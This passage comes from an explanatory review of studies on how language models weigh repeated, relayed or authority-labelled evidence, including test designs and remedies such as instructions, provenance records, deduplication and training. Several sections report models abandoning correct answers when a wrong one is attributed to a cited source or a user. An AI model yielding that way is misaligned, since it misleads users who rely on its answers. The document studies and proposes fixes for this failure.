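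Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found a clearer separation between deference to sources and deference to users. They gave eight models trivia questions with a note endorsing a wrong answer. When the note cited a "verified source", seven of the models abandoned between 45% and 88% of their correct answers. A user claiming to be an expert had less effect in most models, and neither kind of note increased wrong answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kumar and Chopra then identified a pattern of internal activity associated with each kind of note and tested the effect of removing it. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the source pattern reduced agreement with a wrong source by 70 percentage points and with a wrong user by 17. Removing the user pattern reduced agreement with the source by 11 points and with the user by 42.

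These results are compatible because the two studies used different models and methods, and a partial overlap still allows for separate effects. They suggest that a model trained to resist "I think you're wrong" may still give in to "A verified source says you're wrong", even when the user gives no link.

How a claim reaches the model can matter too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a small pilot, presented the same false finding either as tool output or as prose attributed to a person. The weakest model deferred to the finding at similar rates, 83% for tool output and 89% for prose. Another model deferred 8% of the time for tool output and 77% for prose. Shapira and colleagues had found tools especially persuasive, so there may be no general rule about whether models defer more to tools or to people. The pilot had only 20 cases per model.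 It also changed both the named source and the form of delivery, so it can't show which one mattered.

### When repetition beats credibility

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models on conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations. For example, a model might see two tables that give different nationalities for the same person and have to choose between them. The researchers attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media user, and measured how much these labels changed the probability of each answer.

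Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Across all 13, government agencies ranked highest and newspapers next. Models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. A large following is weak evidence of accuracy, especially for a claim that has gone viral.

Schuster and colleagues then set one government agency against social media users in three arrangements. The table shows the average change in the models' original preference under each arrangement.

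| Support for the social media answer | Average change |
|---|---|
| One table attributed to two users | 6 points |
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 34 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30 points |

All 13 models responded mainly to how often the table appeared. They switched to preferring the social media answer when it appeared twice, even if both copies came from one user, but kept preferring the government's answer when it appeared once with two users' names on it. A model that counted sources correctly would have ignored the same user's second copy, and would have given a second user's support the same weight whether the two users had separate copies or shared one.

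In the earlier tests with copied news, by contrast, Llama 3.2 accepted claims that appeared under three outlets' names but rejected three copies from one outlet. Schuster and colleagues also tested a Llama 3.2 model, so the task may explain the difference. Their models had to choose between two equally plausible answers without reasoning first, which gives a small nudge more influence than it would have on a claim the model could reject. The models are also older, and the tables were about invented subjects, so repetition may be much less likely to sway a current assistant defending a fact it knows well.

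Asking a model which source it trusts is a less reliable test than observing which source it follows. Schuster and colleagues compared models' stated and actual preferences for different kinds of source in 195 cases. In 38, the model named one kind as more credible but favoured the other when it had to choose between conflicting facts.

### Recognising copied evidence and using it

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) studied this gap more systematically in *What Counts as Evidence?*, testing 13 models on 500 invented scenarios. In one scenario, the model must decide whether a binder is in the upper or lower cabinet. A trusted record gives its location at 10:00, and messengers later pass on observers' reports about where it was at noon. The model also learns how often each observer has been right before, which is either seven or four times out of eight.

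A model can identify the relevant fact about a source and still not use it. Zhang and colleagues tested models with two observers who had different records and disagreed about where a binder was. They asked which observer had the better record and, in a separate conversation, where the binder was, then swapped the records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better observer 99.5% of the time, but swapping the records had no effect on its answers about the binder's location. GPT-6 Sol always identified the better observer and always followed that observer's report.

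In the independence test, models received two messages based either on two separate observations or on one shared observation. The independence effect is how much more often a model chose the reported location when the observations were separate. It was 70.2 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 55.0 for Claude Opus 4.7, 18.3 for Grok 4.3 and 0.7 for GPT-6 Sol.

A perfect reasoner could get almost the same score as GPT-6 Sol, so the result doesn't show that the model failed to notice copying. Suppose the reasoner starts with a 40% chance that the binder has moved. An observer who is right seven times out of eight has a likelihood ratio of 7, so one report raises the chance to 82% and two independent reports raise it to 97%. The reasoner says the binder has moved in both cases. If the observers are right only half the time, their reports have a ratio of 1, so the reasoner stays at 40% and says the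 binder hasn't moved. The reasoner's independence effect is zero because the test counts only choices, which don't change when the chance rises from 82% to 97%.

GPT-6 Sol's other results fit this explanation. Changing both observers' records from four out of eight to seven out of eight made it choose the reported location 94.3 points more often. It must therefore have chosen that location at least 94.3% of the time when the records were good and at most 5.7% of the time when they were poor. Both rates were within 5.7 points of 0% or 100%, so the independence effect couldn't have been larger than that, even if the model accounted for copying perfectly.

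A high score isn't necessarily better. If a perfect reasoner starts at 10%, one report from an observer with a good record raises the chance to 44% and two independent ones raise it to 84%, so independence changes every choice. When the records are poor, independence changes none, because reports that are no better than chance carry no information. The effect averaged across good and poor records is 50 points, which is the most a perfect reasoner could score. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 both scored higher, so they must have given independence some weight even when the observers did no better than chance. But eight past cases are a small sample, so it might be reasonable for a model to treat an observer who got four right as somewhat better than chance.

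Zhang and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison, starting with one messenger passing on one observation and changing one thing at a time. The table shows the effect of each change, in percentage points.

| Model | The messenger repeats the report | The second copy comes from another messenger | The other messenger reports a separate observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +3 | +1 | +75 |
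| Claude Opus 4.7 | +17 | +10 | +27 |
| Grok 4.3 | −3 | +7 | +35 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2 | +6 | +59 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23 | −1 | +42 |

The messengers in these scenarios pass on records faithfully, so the changes in the first two columns add no evidence and should have no effect. They have almost no effect on GPT-5.4. For Opus 4.7, about half of the total gain from one report to two independent ones came from mere copies. Its independence effect of 55 points does not show this.

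GPT-6 Sol clearly distinguishes a copy from a separate observation, but it wrongly became 23 points less likely to accept a report when it received the same report twice. Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted in a similar way when it was given a note that several news reports were one wire story.

Ordinary accuracy tests would miss these differences. When a trusted record settled where the binder was, all five models in the table answered correctly at least 96% of the time.

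### The user's own view or another chatbot's

No published test appears to vary only whether an objecting user gives their own view or passes on another chatbot's. Shapira and colleagues come close with the sentences in which the user passes on an answer from someone they had asked. Models followed those answers less often than beliefs the user stated as their own, but the source was never a chatbot, and the user never said whether they agreed with it.

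Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, compared the influence of a user with that of another AI, though on moral dilemmas. They asked eight models to give their positions on a seven-point scale on questions such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent serious harm. They then showed each model a position it hadn't chosen, describing it as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o then favoured that position over its original one 91% of the time when the researchers called it the model's own, 44% when they called it the user's and 17% when they called it another AI's. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 80%, 61% and 49%. The labels affected the five newer models much less, with rates for their own supposed answer and another AI's differing by 5 to 27 percentage points.

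This suggests that some models discount another AI's view simply because it comes from an AI, but it doesn't show that they would do so when a user disputes a factual claim. The user in this experiment wasn't contradicting an answer, and moral dilemmas have no agreed solution, so we can't judge whether the discount was correct. Wang and Koch also found that models move less towards more distant positions, but this effect mostly disappeared when they tested the models on factual questions.

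Evidence from other tasks supports the same conclusion but is weaker. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models agreed slightly less with texts labelled as written by a language model than with the same texts labelled as written by a person. The models Bajaj and Tiganj tested yielded more readily to answers labelled as coming from experts, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of being human.

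### How to test it directly

A direct test needs conversations that differ only in where the objection comes from. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) provide a useful template in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*. They put 2,310 scripted challenges to each of 14 models. Each model answered a question once, and the researchers applied every relevant challenge to that same answer, so only the challenge could explain differences in the reply. They varied the type and strength of the challenge but not where it came from.

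The new test could ask about invented ferries, so that nothing in a model's training data gives the answer. In every conversation, the assistant has said that a ferry doesn't take bicycles, and the user replies that it does. The prompt states that the user and a certain chatbot are each right about 80% of such questions and that their errors are unrelated. The researchers then vary two things:

- The user either reached the answer without seeing the chatbot's, or is passing on the chatbot's answer, as they would have done whatever it was.
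- The assistant either saw the chatbot's answer before the user objected, or didn't.

The assistant should start from the same estimate each time. If it has already seen the chatbot say yes, the prompt tells it that 1 in 10 comparable ferries takes bicycles. Otherwise, the prompt says 4 in 13. Both give a 31% chance that this ferry takes them, because the chatbot's yes has a likelihood ratio of 4. After the user objects, the correct estimates are:

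| | User's own answer | Chatbot's answer, passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant had already seen the chatbot's answer | 64% | 31% |
| Assistant hadn't seen it | 64% | 64% |

The origin of the objection should matter only in the top row. If researchers compared the two kinds of objection without controlling what the assistant had already seen, they couldn't tell whether a difference was a mistake.

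The main measure should be how far the assistant's estimate moves. Researchers can ask for the estimate before and after the objection, using separate copies of the conversation so that the first answer doesn't influence the second. Dividing the later odds by the earlier odds gives the likelihood ratio the assistant applied. That ratio should be 4 in three of the conditions and 1 in the other, even if the assistant didn't start at exactly 31%. This measure would also detect a rise from 82% to 97%, which a count of changed answers would miss.

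Researchers should still record whether the answer changed, since users act on answers. They shouldn't count an apology as a change, because 59% of replies with an explicit apology in Alnasser and colleagues' data kept the original claim. They should also ask the assistant, in another copy of the conversation, where the objection came from. If it identifies the source correctly but gives a copied objection full weight, it has the same gap between recognition and use that Zhang and colleagues found.

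The pattern of ratios would show what kind of mistake a model makes, if any:

| User's own answer | Chatbot's answer, already seen | Chatbot's answer, new | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | Correct weighing |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Too little discounting: counts the chatbot twice |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Too much discounting: ignores a new answer because a chatbot gave it |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | Too much discounting: treats a repeat as evidence against the claim |
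| 1 | 1 | 1 | Stubbornness towards every objection |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | Excessive yielding to every objection |

Real results would probably fall between these. A ratio of 2 for an answer the assistant had already seen would mean it had removed half of the weight.

Several controls would help explain a bad result. In one, the chatbot's answer appears twice in the prompt and no user objects. If this moves the assistant as much as a user's repetition does, the cause is repeated text rather than deference to the user. Another control replaces the chatbot with a friend who has the same track record, which would reveal a bias against AI sources. The researchers should also reverse yes and no in half of the conversations and vary the order of the facts, because order alone changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark.

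Four hundred ferries, each used in all four conditions, would be enough to detect a moderate effect. If a model's final answers differed between two conditions for a fifth of the ferries, the margin of error on the difference between those conditions would be about 4 percentage points.

Stating everyone's accuracy makes the correct answer clear, but a model could pass by doing the arithmetic and still misjudge ordinary objections, which come without such figures. A second stage should use real questions with known answers, and collect objections from people who worked alone and from people who passed on a chatbot's reply. Researchers could then calculate how often each kind of objection was right when it contradicted the assistant. If people working alone were right in 30% of these disagreements and relayed chatbot answers were right in 50%, an assistant that yielded more often to people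 working alone would be giving more weight to the less reliable kind of objection.

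## Getting a model to count each source once

To discourage double counting, developers can add an instruction to the prompt, keep a record of who reported what, use a program to remove copies before the model reads them, or train the model further. Each method can also make the model throw away evidence it should keep, especially if it treats everything from one source as a single report.

### What three reports from one source are worth

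Suppose a touring club posts on its noticeboard whether the ferry takes bicycles, and three members each tell the assistant what they read there. If members never misread the board, the second and third reports add nothing. If the board is always right but members often misremember it, their mistakes are independent, and all three reports count in full. Most real cases fall between these two.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built a test with this structure, though with bare statements such as "The state is 1" instead of ferries. Each problem has two sources that give three reports each, and any single report is right 65% of the time. The researchers varied the dependence, which is the correlation between two reports from one source being right. In terms of the noticeboard, the four levels are:

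| Dependence | Chance that the board is right | Chance that a member misreports it | Three agreeing reports are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 3.0 independent reports |
| 0.3 | 75% | 20% | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 69% | 10% | 1.27 |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 1.0 |

The formula for the effective number of sources would give 3, 1.88, 1.36 and 1. The two middle values are slightly too high because the formula is meant for estimates of a quantity, and these are yes-or-no reports.

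One of the study's sample problems, with a dependence of 0.3, is short enough to work by hand. Suppose the assistant starts at 50% and hears from two clubs with separate boards. All three members of the first club say yes, and members of the second say yes, no and yes, in that order.

If the ferry takes bicycles, the first club's board is right with probability 0.749, and all three members then report it correctly with probability 0.801³ = 0.514. Otherwise the board is wrong, and all three must misreport it, which has probability 0.199³ = 0.008. The chance of three yeses is therefore

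0.749 × 0.514 + 0.251 × 0.008 = 0.387.

If the ferry doesn't take bicycles, the two board probabilities swap places:

0.251 × 0.514 + 0.749 × 0.008 = 0.135.

The likelihood ratio is 0.387 ÷ 0.135 = 2.87. A single report has a ratio of 0.65 ÷ 0.35 = 1.86, and 1.86 to the power of 1.70 is 2.87, so the table gives 1.70. In the second club, the no cancels one yes, which leaves a ratio of 1.86, the same as for a single report. Multiplying the two clubs' ratios gives odds of 5.3 to 1, so the assistant should be 84% confident that the ferry takes bicycles.

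An assistant that counts only the earliest report from each club multiplies 1.86 by 1.86 and reaches 78%. One that treats all six reports as independent has four more yeses than noes and reaches 92%. Both are wrong if the dependence is 0.3. If it were 0, 92% would be correct, but counting each club once would still give 78%.

Keeping the earliest report also makes the answer depend on who spoke first. If the second club's no had arrived before its yeses, the assistant would have counted one yes and one no and stayed at 50%, although the evidence was the same. Taking each club's majority answer avoids this, and at a dependence of 0 its average squared error is less than half that of keeping the earliest report.

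### When the instruction makes a model less accurate

Shao and colleagues gave four models 2,976 of these problems, each stating all the probabilities needed to solve it. The models answered every problem with and without an instruction to use only each source's earliest original report and count it once. The table shows how far each model's answers typically were from the correct probability (root-mean-square error, in percentage points), first without the instruction and then with it.

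| Model | Dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 → 21 | 1 → 15 | 0 → 11 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 → 21 | 0 → 15 | 0 → 11 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12 → 21 | 14 → 16 | 15 → 11 | 18 → 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 → 25 | 22 → 21 | 21 → 19 | 17 → 16 |

Without the instruction, Opus and Sol gave the right probability in all but three of their combined 5,952 answers, so there was almost nothing for it to correct. When given the instruction, they followed it perfectly, so their answers had all of the error it introduces. That error is largest when reports under the same source label go wrong independently, because the instruction then discards four useful reports out of six.

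Without the instruction, Haiku overcounted at all four levels of dependence, treating three agreeing reports from one source as if they were worth 3.9, 2.6, 2.2 and 2.9 independent ones. At full dependence the correct number is 1, and with the instruction Haiku gave that number. At a dependence of 0 the correct number is 3, so the instruction took Haiku from counting somewhat too much to counting far too little. The instruction starts to help Haiku at a dependence somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6.

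Luna was the least accurate and often repeated the starting probability. At a dependence of 0, it gave the answer that following the instruction would produce in only 165 of 744 problems, and in 164 of those that answer was the starting probability. Luna still improved slightly at that level, its only statistically clear change. A developer who checked only whether models followed the instruction would have ranked Opus and Sol first and Luna last, even though Luna was the only one of the four that the instruction helped at a dependence of 0.

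The researchers also tried a gentler note, telling models that a copy or rewording adds nothing, that separate reports from one source may add something, and that they should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. The note did almost no harm to any of the four models but helped little. At full dependence, it removed about a tenth as much of Haiku's squared error as the stricter instruction did.

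These problems are tidier than real conversations, where no user tells an assistant the correlation between two cyclists' mistakes. In a follow-up, the researchers described dependence only in words and withheld some of the figures. Opus and Sol still gave agreeing reports relatively less weight at the higher of the two middle levels, but they found the exact answer in fewer than half of the problems, and couldn't have been expected to find it every time without the figures. Opus and Sol could also reason before answering, while Haiku and Luna had reasoning switched off, which may explain some of the gap between them.

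### Labels and records

An instruction is more likely to work when it comes with labels showing which reports belong together. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested models on medical papers, where one clinical trial often produces several publications. In one question about early treatment for HIV, the model first read a report of a trial called START, and then either a later report on the same patients or a report of a separate trial called TEMPRANO.

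GPT-5.5 identified the separate trial every time the researchers asked directly. But when it had to weigh the evidence in other conversations, it called the later START paper independent corroboration in four out of five runs. After the researchers added trial identifiers and an instruction to combine the evidence by trial, GPT-5.5 stopped making this mistake and still gave TEMPRANO credit in all five runs. A question about lung cancer gave the same result. Two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, kept making the mistake on both questions. The runs repeat the same inputs, so they provide evidence from only two medical questions.

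The later START paper is still useful because it follows the patients for longer, but it isn't a second trial. Similarly, if a passenger who described one crossing writes again about another, an assistant should treat the passenger as the same source but the second crossing as a new observation.

Source labels do little if the model can't use them. In tests by Shao and colleagues, every report carried a source label, and sorting the reports under source headings barely changed the four models' average accuracy.

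Labels can also get lost in a long conversation. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) describes an AI agent that keeps its evidence in a file outside the conversation. The file links each fact to its source paper and records whether the fact supports or refutes the claim. The agent reads and edits the file by writing short programs, so the contents don't get compressed or paraphrased as the conversation grows. Zhang and colleagues also included an evidence ledger among the aids in their benchmark.

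An assistant could keep a similar record of objections, with columns for the claim, the person who made it and where that person got it. A program could then group the objections by original source and multiply together one likelihood ratio for each source, so the result wouldn't depend on the model following an instruction. The model would still have to record correctly where each person got the claim.

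### Removing copies

In tests by Metales and colleagues, removing copied news before a model read it greatly reduced how often models accepted copied falsehoods. But the one version left may be the wrong one to keep.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, studied AI agents that save notes between conversations. They put an incorrect answer in an agent's memory, had the agent look it up six times, and then added a verified correction. When the agent only read its memory, it answered 98% of the final questions correctly. When it also saved a new note after each lookup, the notes crowded out the correction, and accuracy fell to 64–68%, depending on the memory system.

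Showing the model only one note from each family of copies, when used alone, cut accuracy from 83% to 65% in the main comparison. This sometimes removed useful context, and the note that remained could still be outdated. Accuracy reached 92% with the full method, which also excluded notes that a correction had replaced and added an instruction to prefer verified facts.

That method needs a reliable correction. When the correction was missing or unreliable, the method lowered accuracy from 38% to 21%. On travel planning, where the model hadn't been repeating old answers, it lost context it needed and accuracy fell from 79% to 69%. A program that removes duplicate posts about the ferry should therefore keep the most detailed version and record how many it removed. Otherwise the assistant might see only "bikes are fine now" and miss the photograph of the notice that another copy included.

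### Training a model to tell relays from observations

In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, to ignore relays but still respond to new observations. The training relies on what they call provenance equivalence. Two conversations are equivalent if they contain the same set of distinct, relevant observations, however many times people repeat them.

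For example, one conversation might contain only Ava's measurement showing that a valve is open. A second might also include Cleo, who read Ava's report and repeated it. Cleo adds no new evidence, so a model should give the same probability that the valve is open in both conversations. If Ben then makes his own measurement, it should change the model's estimate by the same amount in each. The size of that change depends on Ben's record of past measurements, which the prompt supplies.

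The researchers wrote 4,000 sets of matched conversations and trained the models to minimise

total error = task + 4 × invariance + 2 × update + order.

- **Task** measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct ones in some of the conversations.
- **Invariance** measures how much the model moves when a conversation gains only relays or irrelevant observations.
- **Update** measures how far the model's response to a new observation is from the correct response, including after a series of relays.
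- **Order** measures how much the model's answer changes when two observations swap places.

For comparison, they trained other copies of the same models on the task term alone. In the main test, eight relays followed an observation, each quoting the model's own previous probability. The comparison version of Qwen drifted by 1.01 in log-odds on average, enough to move a probability of 50% to 73%. The fully trained version drifted by 0.09, enough to move 50% to 52%. Full training reduced the drift by 91% for Qwen and 89% for Phi.

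A model could achieve this by ignoring everything it reads, so the researchers also compared pairs of reports with the same author and result. One report in each pair relayed an earlier measurement, and the other described a new one. The comparison models reproduced only 3% and 7% of the correct difference between the two, so they treated relayed and new measurements almost identically. The fully trained models reproduced 78% and 77%, and their errors in responding to ordinary new observations stayed about the same as before.

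The error in updating on new evidence, much of it measured after relays, fell by an average of 41% for Qwen and 44% for Phi. It fell by 91% and 86% on problems like those in training, but by only 11% and 14% when the starting probabilities and track records took values that the models hadn't seen. On those problems, the models' probabilities also became slightly less accurate overall. The models seem to have learned less about how much weight to give each report than about which reports to count. The full training also used nearly twice as many versions of each conversation as the comparison did, so the formula may not account for all of the improvement.

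The main limit is that the researchers specified in every report which earlier report it cited, if any, and whether its author had measured anything. A simple program that read the same prompts calculated the correct answer to all 16,800 of them. When sources are labelled this clearly, a developer could use such a program instead of training a model. Training would be more valuable if the model also counted each source once in ordinary messages, but the researchers didn't test that.

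Real users write things like "apparently bikes are fine now", which doesn't show where the claim came from. The assistant may count a post twice if it mistakes such a remark for the user's own observation, and it discards a passenger's observation if it takes it for a repeated post. A model that has learned to trust labels might also believe a user who pastes a post and adds "I checked this myself". When the assistant can't tell where a claim came from, it does better to use the earlier formula for a user who may have copied than to label the claim as observed or repeated.

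### When users bring back the assistant's own words

A user's objection can repeat the assistant's own earlier answer. Suppose the assistant told a user last week that the ferry takes bicycles. The user posted the answer on a cycling forum, where three people repeated it. This week the assistant says that the ferry doesn't take bicycles, and the user replies that four people say it does.

Huang and colleagues simulated a loop of this kind. In each of three rounds, the model received its own answer back, along with one to three repetitions by simulated people, who repeated it more often when the model was confident. No new evidence arrived, but the comparison version of Qwen drifted far enough to turn 50% confidence into 79%. With the full training, the drift would turn 50% into only 59%. For Phi, the corresponding figures were 75% and 52%. Because a formula stood in for the people, the simulation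 doesn't show how often this happens in real conversations.

In the ferry example, the forum members add no evidence beyond last week's answer. How much weight that answer deserves depends on how the assistant produced it. If it came from the same training data as this week's answer, the assistant has drawn two different answers from one source. If the two are equally reliable, they cancel, and the assistant should go back to what it would believe about a ferry it knew nothing about. It has no good reason to adopt last week's answer or to insist on this week's.

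If the assistant opened the ferry company's page last week but can't open it now, the old answer relays evidence missing from the current conversation and can count in full, like the doctor's letter about the wrist. The assistant should ask for the original conversation, or at least the part that shows the link. It should also check who first said that the ferry takes bicycles, because last week's answer may only have repeated what the user told it.

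A forum member may also have written, "Yes, and I took mine on Saturday." The "yes" relays the old answer, while the rest is a new observation. Only the observation adds weight, however many times members repeated the old answer.

An assistant with long-term memory can create this loop without help from users, as the agents that saved notes did. If it saves the note "the ferry takes bicycles", that will look like evidence when it reads the note next month. A note that records where the claim came from, such as "the user said the ferry takes bicycles" or "answered from training data, not checked", would be much harder to mistake for a fresh observation.

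### Choosing a remedy

A developer should first find out whether the model overcounts, since Opus and Sol got worse at a task they had already mastered. Shao and colleagues recommend running the model with and without the remedy on questions with known answers and comparing Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a model gives a claim and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if true and 0 if false, so lower scores are better. If the ferry does take bicycles, an answer of 92% scores about 0.01 and one of 78% scores about 0.05. The remedy is worth using if it lowers the average score clearly enough to justify the extra work.

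The test should use the same answer format as the product. When the researchers reran their test with a prompt that forbade written reasoning, Haiku gave the exact probability in 75 of 998 problems, down from 375. Developers should also repeat the test for each new model version.

The choice depends mostly on what the assistant reads. Viral posts mostly repeat other people's reports, so removing copies or counting each chain once usually loses little information. Three crew members quoted on the ferry company's page share a source label but may each have seen something different, and a rule that counts the page once would discard two of their accounts. For a capable model, "count each observation once" is a safer instruction than "count each source once", although none of these studies tested that wording. A small model that ignores instructions probably needs a program to group the reports.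 Training is an option only for developers who can change the model, and they need both examples in which repetition adds nothing and examples in which a new report adds a lot.

A test made up entirely of copies can miss over-discounting, because it rewards a model for ignoring everything after the first report. The test should also include separate observations from one source, and new observations that arrive after a run of relays. Suppose an assistant at 20% would move to 50% on hearing from one passenger. If it first sees ten reposts of a claim it has already counted, it should stay at 20%, and the passenger's report should still move it to 50%. If it reaches only 30%, it has applied a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 instead of 4, and is discounting the passenger because of the reposts.
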